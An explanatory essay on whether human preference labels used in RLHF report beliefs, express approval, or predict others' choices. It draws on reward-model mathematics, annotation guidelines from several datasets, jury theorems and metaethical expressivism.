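# Whether a human preference label reports, expresses or predicts an attitude

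## A preference label and the three things it might be saying

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and the model tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. They then adjust the model towards answers that people want, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. A preference label is the record of one such comparison. An annotator, whom the developers pay or recruit, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one of them, sometimes with a degree of strength.

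An annotator who marks one response as better may be stating something she believes, voicing her approval, or guessing what other people would choose. The click is the same in each case, but what makes a label bad depends on which of these she is doing, and so does what a developer may conclude from a hundred thousand labels.

### How annotators produce the labels

Developers rely on human judgments because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that comparisons are practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. Annotators first rank outputs by some criterion. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same item, fit a reward model that can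 score any response, and use those scores to train the language model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but the meaning of a label is just as uncertain there.

The largest recent public example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues gathered labels on 40,476 items from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Each item showed a conversation and two candidate replies from different models. Three to five people judged each item independently, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, with "better" and "slightly better" in between for each response. A separate option covered pairs in which neither reply was valid. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not consult a language model.

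Before training, the team kept the three judgments on each item that agreed best, discarded the item if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged the three and rounded the result. If two annotators call A much better and two call B much better, for example, any three of them will disagree sharply, so the item is discarded. The team reasoned that such a split points to an overly subjective task or to something an annotator missed. Wang and colleagues found very high inter-annotator agreement in the remaining data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), which they attribute partly to the filtering. The figure therefore cannot show how much people agree about responses in general.

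The strength of a preference is often lost too. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built one of the first general-purpose preference datasets in 2022, their annotators used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they couldn't declare a tie. But according to Lambert, the reward model was trained only on which side of the middle each rating fell. An annotator who was nearly indifferent therefore supplied the same training signal as one who was appalled by the losing response.

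### How a reward model learns from them

The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a number. Write r(x, A) for the score it gives response A to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability of choosing A rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

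Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices least surprising. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A, and let z be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if she chose B. The cross-entropy loss for that label is

loss = −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]

and the developers adjust the model to bring down the average over all labels. If 70% of annotators choose A, the average loss for the pair is lowest when p = 0.7, which requires a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A model that starts with no opinion, at a gap of zero, has a loss of 0.69 on this pair. At a gap of 0.85 the loss is 0.61, and no other gap does better.

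Few pairs collect enough labels to show a 70% split directly, so the reward model learns such proportions by pooling many similar pairs. The formula assumes that the gaps between responses add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a third response C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 84% of the time. People's choices may not fit that pattern. The formula also gives no finite gap for a unanimous vote, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Losses of this type are prone to overfitting, so Wang and colleagues made only one pass through their data.

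This mathematics does not depend on what the annotator meant. Elo ratings in chess use essentially the same formula, with a won game in place of a chosen response, and a chess player does not mean anything by winning. The gap is 0.85 whether the 70% above is the share of annotators who believe that A is the better response, the share who like A more, or the share who think that most users would pick A. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the formula, and the obvious place to look is the question that the annotators were answering.

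### What the annotators were asked

Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and the leading companies rarely release the instructions their annotators work from. OpenAI did release its guidelines for InstructGPT, the 2022 system by Ouyang and colleagues that set the pattern for much later work. Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had already trained on comparisons of summaries in 2020. The public instructions differ more than the shared name "preference data" suggests.

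Some studies ask annotators directly for a preference. The 16 annotators for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) read two long research reports and had to choose either "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2". The guidelines named four dimensions to consider but set no weights, because the designers wanted to capture how people trade the dimensions off. A calibration exercise beforehand aligned the annotators' understanding of the dimensions without imposing one correct taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) goes further by instructing its 3,603 annotators in five countries to follow their individual opinion rather than an external rubric. The same paper says that collecting "preference" data often involves such a rubric.

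Wang and colleagues used the word "better", and their guidelines leave little room for the annotator's own taste. Helpfulness comes first and should determine the strength of the label, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and complexity matter only when everything else is tied. Annotators also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, without first-person phrases such as "I think that...". About half of the justifications contain words related to correctness, and about half contain words related to clarity and coherence. This is poor evidence that the annotators were describing the responses rather than themselves, because the guidelines had ruled out the other way of writing. The guidelines do allow for taste at the bottom of the scale, where "slightly better" also covers cases in which "the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference". A label of "much better"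 is therefore a judgment about quality, while "slightly better" may reflect the annotator's taste. A developer who reduces the scale to a binary signal mixes these two kinds of label.

A project can define "more helpful" as a question about the annotator, even though the phrase sounds like another question about the response's quality. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, told annotators that the more helpful response was "whatever answer you personally find more useful", and invited them to think about which one they would like to get back from the chatbot. The document does not name its project, but it probably belongs to the work in Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, which matches its author, year and scale of 1 to 8. In that work, annotators from the data company Scale AI compared four open models. The project used the labels to rank existing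 models and did not train a reward model on them.

The most recent wording is also the most explicit about whose point of view to take. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a response that drew on stored facts about them with one that did not, and had to judge purely on "which response you would prefer to receive as a user". They were the actual users, since the queries came from their own ChatGPT histories. The same question is harder for a paid annotator reading a stranger's prompt. She has to imagine wanting what the stranger wanted, and it is unclear whether she would then be consulting her own preferences or guessing at the stranger's.

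Other instructions leave out the annotator's own preferences. In *Ranking assistant replies*, the non-profit LAION had volunteers order replies by "how well they adhere to the guidelines". To check an automatic judge's verdicts, *CommunityBench* (2026) had annotators read a profile of an online community and choose the response that better reflected its persona, which they could do well even if they disliked the community.

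An instruction shows what the designers wanted to know, but annotators may have answered an easier, related question instead. It would take an experiment to find out whether changing the wording even changes the labels.

### One click, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a user shares a business plan for a café and asks what the assistant thinks of it. In response A, the assistant warmly agrees that the plan is promising. In response B, it bluntly points out that the expected sales do not cover the rent. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of the values behind people's rankings, lists this kind of conflict, "empathy versus directness", among the trade-offs that people weigh when they judge responses to value-sensitive prompts.

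If an annotator's choice of response A is a report, it makes a claim about either the response or the annotator. The choice could instead express an attitude or predict one, which makes four possibilities.

| Reading | What choosing A amounts to | What would make it a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| Report about the response | "A is better" | B is the better response |
| Report about oneself | "I prefer A" | She in fact prefers B |
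| Expression | Approval of A, voiced much as applause voices it | She does not approve of A |
| Prediction | "Most users would choose A" | Most users would choose B |

The two kinds of report can easily differ. An annotator can think that B is the better response, since it may save the user a great deal of money, and still know that she would rather receive A. The relevant evidence differs too. Checking the rent against the sales forecast helps to settle whether A is better, but not whether she prefers it. If she chooses A and a second annotator chooses B, at least one of them is mistaken if their labels report which response is better, but both may be right if the labels report their own preferences.

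Reporting a preference and expressing one are harder to tell apart, because the same liking for A can lie behind both. The difference is that a report can be sincere but false, as when an annotator who thinks of herself as someone who values straight talk marks B because of that self-image, though A actually pleases her more. An expression can't fail in this way. Applause, for example, can be insincere or accidental, but it makes no claim about the person clapping that could be false.

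Prediction depends least on the annotator's own view of the café. She may think A is the worse response, dislike it, and choose it anyway because she expects most users to enjoy encouragement. Her answer also depends on whose choice she is predicting. If she is guessing what the developers want and believes they value candour, she will choose B.

### The annotator's act and the developer's use of it

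A developer can learn from the labels without first settling which reading is right, as a comparison with pain shows. A groan does not state that one is in pain, so nobody can reply to it with "that's false". A doctor who hears the groan can still infer that the patient is in pain and, if it came when she pressed on the left side, roughly where. The doctor draws these conclusions herself, and they are not part of what the patient did in groaning.

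Her conclusion depends on the fact that people in pain groan and other people mostly don't. It is weaker if the patient has another reason to groan, such as hoping for a prescription. Similarly, even if an annotator who chooses A is only voicing approval, a developer may infer that she approves of A, then that people like her would probably approve too, and then perhaps that A is the better response. Each inference needs its own support. In the café case the last one looks weakest, since a warm reply is pleasant to read whether or not the sales cover the rent.

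Conversely, an annotator may sincerely report that A is better, while a developer who doubts the annotator's grasp of business treats the label purely as evidence of what pleases readers. Coyne describes a use that may not involve evidence at all. He argues that when annotators simply say which output they prefer, designers can treat the answer as a decision they have reason to follow, rather than as information about some further fact. His account of the roles that labels can play is mainly about the reasons they give developers.

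Researchers often move from the act of labeling to a use of the label without saying that they are making an inference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* introduces the reward score as a representation of "response quality", although its participants had said only which response they would prefer to receive. The inference may be a good one, especially where the aim is to please those same users. Elsewhere the paper does make the distinction, and warns against treating a predicted preference for responses that use personal memories as consent to collect or keep those memories.

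OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used preference rankings for a purpose even further from what participants did when they made them. About 1,000 participants ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposals for new wording. No participant had read the whole document or voted on a change to it. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have had to go back and ask participants to know whether they supported a proposed rule.

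## The label as a report of what the annotator believes

If a preference label is a report, an annotator who chooses response A has asserted something, and she may be wrong. Her assertion could be about the response ("A is better") or about herself ("I prefer A"). The first reading is better supported, because much of what developers do with annotators would be odd if annotators could not make mistakes.

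### Facts, reasons and corrections

Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree from the people who judged science and mathematics responses, and software engineering experience from those who judged code. These requirements, like the project's web searches and written reasons, make sense if the annotator has to work out which program will run, but they would be a strange way to find out what she likes. Expertise can also refine taste, as it does in a wine judge, but that does little to explain the web searches.

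A belief should also change when the evidence is against it. Suppose an annotator chooses a response that gives the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, as 500 mg twice a day, and a colleague then shows her that it is 100 mg. She will presumably switch to the other response and admit that she was wrong, whereas someone who stops liking olives doesn't say that she was wrong to like them.

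Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested a similar pair of treatments in an experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medication. Among those whose answer included some sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after they learned that the answer was correct, and fell by 1.42 points after they learned that it was incorrect. But the researchers had asked participants for a final rating in light of that news, so some change was to be expected, and nobody had to revise a choice between two responses.

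*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides a more telling test. Its 210 participants read exchanges in which one partner described a puzzle piece and an AI system, GPT-4.1, tried to pick it out, then decided whether to accept the AI's move. Each participant saw only one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Correct moves they accepted | Wrong moves they accepted |
|---|---|---|
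| The AI's original, generic message | 79% | 78% |
| A message describing the piece it had picked | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same hedges, placed where the AI itself was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With the generic messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The descriptions cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and did not change their acceptance of right ones, though people thought both versions sounded equally confident. They were evidently comparing the piece the partner had asked for with the piece the AI had picked, as people do when forming a belief.

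The argument from correction still has a gap, because likes also depend on beliefs. A reader may enjoy a response until she learns that its figures are invented. If she then changes her label, her original choice must have rested on a belief, but it need not have stated one. A weaker objection is that corrections often fail. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), speakers of English, German and Chinese rated false statements before and after reading a language model's response to them, and most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. But a person who misses an unclear correction hasn't refused to revise her belief.

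Sometimes an annotator may notice an error and not report it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to check machine-generated annotations. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked something as wrong made significantly fewer corrections, and bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference. If these participants saw the errors they let through, their labels were false reports made to save effort.

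Many projects also test annotators against gold labels, the answers that developers or experts fix in advance. An annotator who fails such a test seems to have got something wrong, but Coyne argues that when the designers write the gold labels, the test measures whether the annotator agrees with them. He reports that the InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off for annotators, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Gold labels support the belief reading best when the answer rests on something other than the designers' opinion, such as a dosage table.

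### Many annotators and one question

If annotators hold beliefs about the same fact, asking more annotators should help. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. Suppose that one of two responses is better, that each annotator picks it with the same probability, greater than one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority in a group of three or more is then more likely to be right than any single annotator, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

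Take nine annotators who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. Exactly five are right 25.1% of the time, six 25.1%, seven 16.1%, eight 6.0% and all nine 1.0%, so the majority is right about 73% of the time. With three such annotators the majority would be right 65% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

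The theorem assumes competence, meaning that each annotator is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that further. The theorem also assumes independence, meaning that, given which response is better, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If eight people copy a first voter who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Annotators who share a trainer may also make correlated mistakes, in subtler ways. Wang and colleagues noticed that their general, science and code labels clustered around "better", while the multilingual labels clustered around no difference. They suspect that the two companies supplying the annotators had trained them differently, though easier prompts could also explain the pattern.

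A shared bias can make a majority vote much less accurate without changing the average annotator's accuracy. Suppose that annotators are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs. In the remaining fifth, the worse response is so fluent that each annotator is right only 20% of the time, which leaves each right 60% of the time overall. A majority of nine gets 90% of the ordinary pairs right and 2% of the misleading ones, or 72% overall, which is close to the 73% above. But a majority of 101 reaches only 80%, where independent annotators would have reached 98%, because the majority is almost always wrong about the misleading pairs, however many annotators are added.

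Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the problem either. Three annotators who are misled by the same fluent error agree perfectly, so their labels would pass the filter in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

### Confident answers

An assertive tone could plausibly cause such a bias, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that it did in an experiment with the models of that time. They instructed the models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who marked errors. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves for comparison, though they admit that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors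 than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

More recent evidence supports this. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated the accuracy of answers with a sign of high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for answers with a sign of low confidence. They rated correct answers above incorrect ones by the same amount. Both effects are small, and most of the signs were labels or percentages beneath the answer, so this is a bias towards stated confidence more than towards a confident tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people also heeded hedges that they should have ignored. The AI's uncertainty did not predict its mistakes on the moves that people judged, but hedges based on that uncertainty reduced their acceptance of correct moves from 79% to 60%.

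These results count less against the belief reading than they might seem to, because an annotator misled by a confident tone still believes what she reports. She is less competent in Condorcet's sense, though, so her report is weaker evidence.

Another result from Hosking and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that labels report beliefs. They included some answers that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as containing more factual errors, although the instructions had told them to judge factuality in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people formed a bad first impression and concluded that errors were likely, in which case the labels would still report a belief. But crowdworkers may also have used "contains a factual error" as one more way to mark an answer down, in which case the label would express disapproval despite having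 the form of a report.

Citations may impress people in the same way that confidence does. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes by people who compared AI systems that could search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim beside them (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This is only a correlation, and it did not hold in *SciArena* (2025), where people voting on answers to questions about scientific literature favoured supporting citations and marked down irrelevant ones. Human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. People who ask about scientific literature may be more likely to check what a citation supports.

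Some apparent biases in preference labels may reflect real differences in quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training examples and found that when only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, jargon or list formatting. Across these features, people's preferences ran slightly against the exaggerated version (an average correlation of −0.12). Lists may do well in ordinary data partly because good answers often come as lists. Reward models don't reliably separate such features from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty.

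### When nobody defines "helpful"

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) relied on the crowd more openly than most in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness data, they asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response, but let them interpret those terms "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset about as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Coyne cites the project as a case of treating annotators as sources of evidence.

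The crowd was not a jury in Condorcet's sense, because the person chatting with the model chose between its two responses, so each pair ordinarily received only one vote. Any pooling took place when the reward model learned from many similar pairs. The crowd was also small at first, and about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data when the team began choosing which workers to keep.

Pooling the crowdworkers' labels seems to have helped. On about 320 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One would expect this if individual mistakes cancel out in a large dataset, but individual quirks of taste would cancel out in the same way.

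The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers is just as ambiguous. If every comparison had a right answer, and both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, 63% agreement would mean that each was right about 75% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). But two groups with partly overlapping tastes could produce the same figure without anyone being right or wrong.

A single label can be a report even if nobody has defined its key word, just as people can make true and false statements about what is dangerous without first defining "dangerous". A problem arises when a developer combines labels from annotators who understand the word differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean that a response covers everything, and another takes it to mean that the response saves the user time, they may choose differently without either being mistaken, and there is then no single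 claim for the majority to be right about.

The appeal to the wisdom of the crowd works only if the crowdworkers shared a rough idea of helpfulness and applied it imperfectly. This is somewhat plausible, because they wrote the requests themselves and knew what help they wanted. Bai and colleagues also dropped comparisons with the weakest available preference, which removed some cases where the worker's belief, if any, was weak. But *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a later audit of the dataset, lists "conceptualization failures" among the dataset's faults.

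The belief reading fits honesty less well than helpfulness. The team told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with broken links, which they could have discovered by clicking. When workers did not make such checks, their labels can report at most that a response seemed honest.

### Whether there is a fact to report

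The main objection to the belief reading is that, for many pairs, neither response is really better. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem for his mother and gets two, one funny and one tender. An annotator can check the spelling and whether each poem gets the mother's age right, but if both pass, it is hard to see what other fact she could report. Coyne says there is no objectively correct tone for a language model. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the winning response as the correct one, and note that many prompts have no single correct answer.

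Even if there is no fact about which of two poems is better, an annotator who labels one as better may still be making a claim. An astrologer who says that Tuesday is lucky for Leos makes a claim, though no fact about luck could make it true. Labels on poems could be claims of this kind, but then developers would be training models on thousands of untrue reports. The belief reading is easier to defend if there is some fact that the labels describe.

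The instructions might supply a standard for which response is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to penalise any response in the wrong language, so if a user asked a question in Korean and only one reply was in English, that reply was worse under the rules. An annotator who overlooked this made a mistake, whatever her taste. But the rules don't cover every case, and few would settle a comparison between poems. Where they do apply, the label reports that a response is better by these guidelines, which the developers could have written differently.

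The user's goal is a less arbitrary source of facts about which response is better. If the would-be café owner from the earlier example wants to know whether to sign a lease, the blunt response serves him better, because the expected sales do not cover the rent. An annotator who misses this is wrong, even if no guideline says so. This approach works for many practical requests, but less well when the goal is unclear or mixed. The café owner may want both a sound decision and some encouragement, and an annotator cannot tell from the rent figures how to weigh the two. Miroyan and colleagues stress that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it. Three experts judged 100 of their samples and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the experts did not know what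 the users wanted.

A more ambitious reply defines "better" through people's responses. On one account of colour, a tomato is red if it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight. A response-dependent account of quality has the same form:

A is better than B for a given prompt if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would favour A.

One response might be better than another if people would choose it under certain conditions, such as having read both in full and knowing which of their claims are false. There can then be a fact even about which of two poems is better, and a tired annotator can get it wrong. She isn't necessarily predicting anyone's choice. She may be describing the response, just as someone who calls a tomato red is describing the tomato, even if she is right because of how it would look to other people.

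This account changes what the jury arithmetic means. The 60% that was each annotator's accuracy is now the share of suitable judges who favour a response. If 60% of them favour the tender poem, nine drawn at random will produce a majority for it 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time, chance in the sampling produces a majority against it.

It also shows the account's weakness. The 40% who favour the funny poem are suitable judges too, and they have read both poems with care. If the majority settles which poem is better, they are mistaken only because others outnumber them. If "better" requires that suitable judges converge, there is again no fact about which poem is better. Someone must also decide who counts as suitable, and defining suitable judges as "people who can tell which response is better" would be circular. In Coyne's example of offensiveness, a community's own standards settle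 the question, and the choice of judges is fairly natural. For the birthday poem, the most suitable judge is probably the mother, who was not among the people asked.

The belief reading is therefore convincing for doses, code and rent, but strained for tone. Coyne calls the choice of standard behind an annotator's question "effectively a metaethical question". Metaethics is the study of what evaluative claims mean and whether any facts make them true. He recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. Much preference data doesn't separate them, so one click may combine a belief about a dose with a liking for the prose around it.

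### "I prefer A"

An annotator who doubts that either poem is better can still make the safer claim that she prefers one of them. There is usually a fact about whether she does, although Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often lack the preferences their answers suggest.

An annotator's report of her own preference can be false. She might mark the blunt response only because she thinks of herself as valuing straight talk. Her mistake would be about herself, so the arguments from checking and expertise give little support to this version of the belief reading. A pharmacist's training qualifies them to correct her about a dose but not about what she prefers, and a gold label for her preferences would have to come from somebody who already knew them.

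Disagreement is a bigger problem for the view that labels are self-reports. Suppose Ana chooses the tender poem and Ben the funny one. On that view, their labels don't contradict each other, just as Ana's "I was born in May" doesn't contradict Ben's "I was born in June". Yet annotators who choose differently often think they disagree. Ben may answer "No, that one's too sentimental", and Ana may defend her choice or give way. "No" is a natural reply to "The tender poem is better", but an odd one to "I prefer the tender poem" unless Ben thinks Ana is lying or deceiving herself.

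The choice of reading also affects what a developer should do with a split vote. If the labels are self-reports, a sharp split is not evidence that any annotator missed something, and a filter like the one in *HelpSteer3-Preference* discards true reports. Coyne similarly considers inter-annotator agreement an inappropriate check on quality when annotators represent the range of views in a population.

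A defender of the self-report reading could say that Ana and Ben disagree about something else, such as which poem the mother would enjoy. Sometimes they do, but they might agree about that and still argue. The defender could also read "I prefer" as short for "people like us prefer", which would make the two claims conflict. But Ana would then be speaking for people she has not consulted, and her label would be close to a prediction. It is simpler to say that Ana and Ben disagree in attitude. Each favours a poem that the other doesn't, and a developer who trains one model on both labels cannot fully satisfy both. But this disagreement is between their preferences, and it would exist even if neither had reported anything.

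## The label as an expression of approval

Ana and Ben prefer different poems, and on the expression reading their labels express those preferences without stating anything. When Ana clicks on the tender poem, she does something like cheering for it, and a cheer can't be false. The idea comes from expressivism, a family of views in metaethics on which calling something good or wrong expresses an attitude towards it. Philosophers developed these views for moral sentences, and some of their arguments apply to clicks more easily than others do.

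### Expressing a feeling and saying that one has it

A. J. Ayer gave a stark version of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that if he tells someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", the only fact he states is that the person stole the money. The word "wrongly" shows that the speaker disapproves, as a horrified tone of voice would. Ayer meant the account to cover judgments of beauty as well as morality, so it extends naturally to judgments of poems.

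Ayer distinguished his view from subjectivism, on which "Stealing is wrong" means something like "I disapprove of stealing". On that view, the sentence is about the speaker and is false if she doesn't disapprove. In Ayer's example of the difference, a man can express boredom by saying "I am bored", but he can also express it through his tone while talking about something else, without stating that he is bored.

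In arguing against subjectivism, Ayer points out that a man who admits that he sometimes approves of what is wrong doesn't contradict himself, as he would if "wrong" simply meant "I disapprove". Similarly, an annotator comparing the two replies to the café plan can sensibly say "I prefer A, but B is better". If approval were only a matter of liking, the annotator would be favoring each reply over the other.

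An expressivist therefore needs an attitude that can differ from a first reaction. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes feeling a flash of resentment when someone takes the piece of cake he had hoped for. He then reasons that the other person had as much right to it, and the resentment may subside. For Gibbard, judging that resentment is unwarranted is something like planning not to resent. An annotator may likewise feel irritated by the blunt reply, think about the lease, and decide that she favours the reply. Her label can express that considered attitude. The philosopher Ayars notes that some expressivists think this attitude is itself a preference, in which case the label would literally express a preference.

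### Insincere and careless labels

If choosing A expresses a preference for A, the label is good when the annotator has that preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, emotivists such as Ayer can explain moral words in a similar way, as conventional devices for an act that is sincere only if the speaker has the matching attitude. An annotator who likes the shorter reply but marks the longer one because she thinks reviewers reward length is insincere, though she hasn't made a false statement about either reply.

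Carelessness can spoil a label in two ways. An annotator who always presses the left-hand button to finish early expresses no preference between the responses. Another may skim both responses, miss a paragraph in which one contradicts itself, and sincerely prefer that one. Her label expresses a real preference, but one based on too little reading.

The expression reading can also accommodate corrections. The annotator who chose the response with the wrong dose of labetalol based her preference on a mistake about the drug, but her label was not a statement about the dose.

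A gold label can still be used to detect carelessness. If one response is a clear answer and the other is a string of random words, an annotator who chooses the random words was almost certainly not paying attention, because hardly anyone would prefer them. If both responses are competent poems, an annotator who disagrees with the gold label may only have different taste from the person who wrote it.

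### How two preferences can clash

Ayer accepted that, on his view, people never really dispute about value. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, neither has said anything that the other can contradict. They can still argue about the effects of thrift, and this often settles the matter, because people with a similar upbringing tend to react alike once they agree on the facts. If they agree on the facts and still react differently, Ayer thought, they have nothing left to argue about.

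The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson argued that people can disagree by holding opposing attitudes. *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, which Stevenson later called disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something, the other disfavours it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. In his example, two friends are planning an evening together, and one wants to go to the cinema while the other wants to go to the symphony. They disagree even though neither is mistaken about any fact.

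The two friends can still give each other reasons. One mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, hoping that his friend, who admires her, will change his mind. The friend replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Stevenson argues that attitudes often depend on beliefs, so people who come to agree about the facts may also come to agree in attitude. Ana might win Ben over to the tender poem by telling him that the mother dislikes jokes about her age. But Stevenson also imagined two people who know every consequence of a public dole and still disagree about it, because one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. Ana and Ben could also know the same facts and still disagree if she cares more for tenderness than he does.

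Annotators usually work alone, so Ana may not know that Ben exists, much less want to change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* deals with such cases by distinguishing the state of disagreement from the activity of disagreeing. Two strangers can be in a state of disagreement if their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Ana and Ben are in that state if one model has to serve them both. If each had a separate model, their tastes would still differ, but both could be satisfied.

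Stevenson also considered defining "good" as what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences, which is close to the response-dependent account of "better". He objected that a vote would then be the final proof of what is good, and that anyone who thinks little of majority taste would reject that proof without misunderstanding the word. On the expression reading, someone who knows that most annotators favour the tender poem can still side with the minority without making a factual mistake.

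The clash between Ana and Ben does not seem to show whether their labels express preferences or report them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes such conflict as a supposed advantage of expressivism over subjectivism, because two people's reports of their own attitudes don't contradict each other, whereas the attitudes themselves can conflict. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, plausibly reply that subjectivists can appeal to the same conflict. If one fan says "I believe that Chicago will win" and another says "I believe that Boston will win", they disagree, though each has truly described his own mind.

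### Why a click fits better than a sentence

The most famous objection to expressivism, the Frege–Geach problem, hardly applies to a bare click. It is named after the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher Peter Geach. Ayer's account may work for someone who asserts "Lying is wrong", but people can also say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying. The words "lying is wrong" seem to mean the same in both sentences, so their meaning can't consist in voicing disapproval. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, illustrated the problem when Dall'Agnol (2002) interviewed him for *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, pointing out that nobody can say "if hurray to be kind to your mother".

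A labeler's click resembles a thumbs up, which Bar-On, in *Expression and Meaning*, lists with tipping one's hat among conventional non-verbal expressions. Unlike a sentence, a click never occurs inside an "if" clause. A scale for strength of preference is also compatible with the view that labels express approval, since a person can cheer loudly or politely.

An annotator given a forced choice, unlike an audience, often can't keep quiet. Gibbard divides deciding what to do into two stages. A person first forms preferences, and if two options come out equally good, she then simply picks one to avoid getting stuck between them. An annotator who likes two responses equally has to do the same on a scale with no midpoint, such as the one Bai and colleagues used. Her label then expresses no preference, although it appears to.

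Whether a label expresses approval also depends on the question the annotator is asked. If the question is "Which do you prefer?", she can answer honestly just by voicing her attitude. But her attitude doesn't settle which response is more accurate, since she may dislike a response and still think it the more accurate one. If she is asked about accuracy and marks her favourite instead, as some crowdworkers may have done in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, she has not answered the question.

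An annotator who answers "Which is better?" may be expressing approval of a response, or she may be describing it as better by the guidelines, which she could do without approving of the guidelines. Ayer noticed a similar ambiguity in "wrong", which can express the speaker's disapproval or describe what a particular society finds repugnant.

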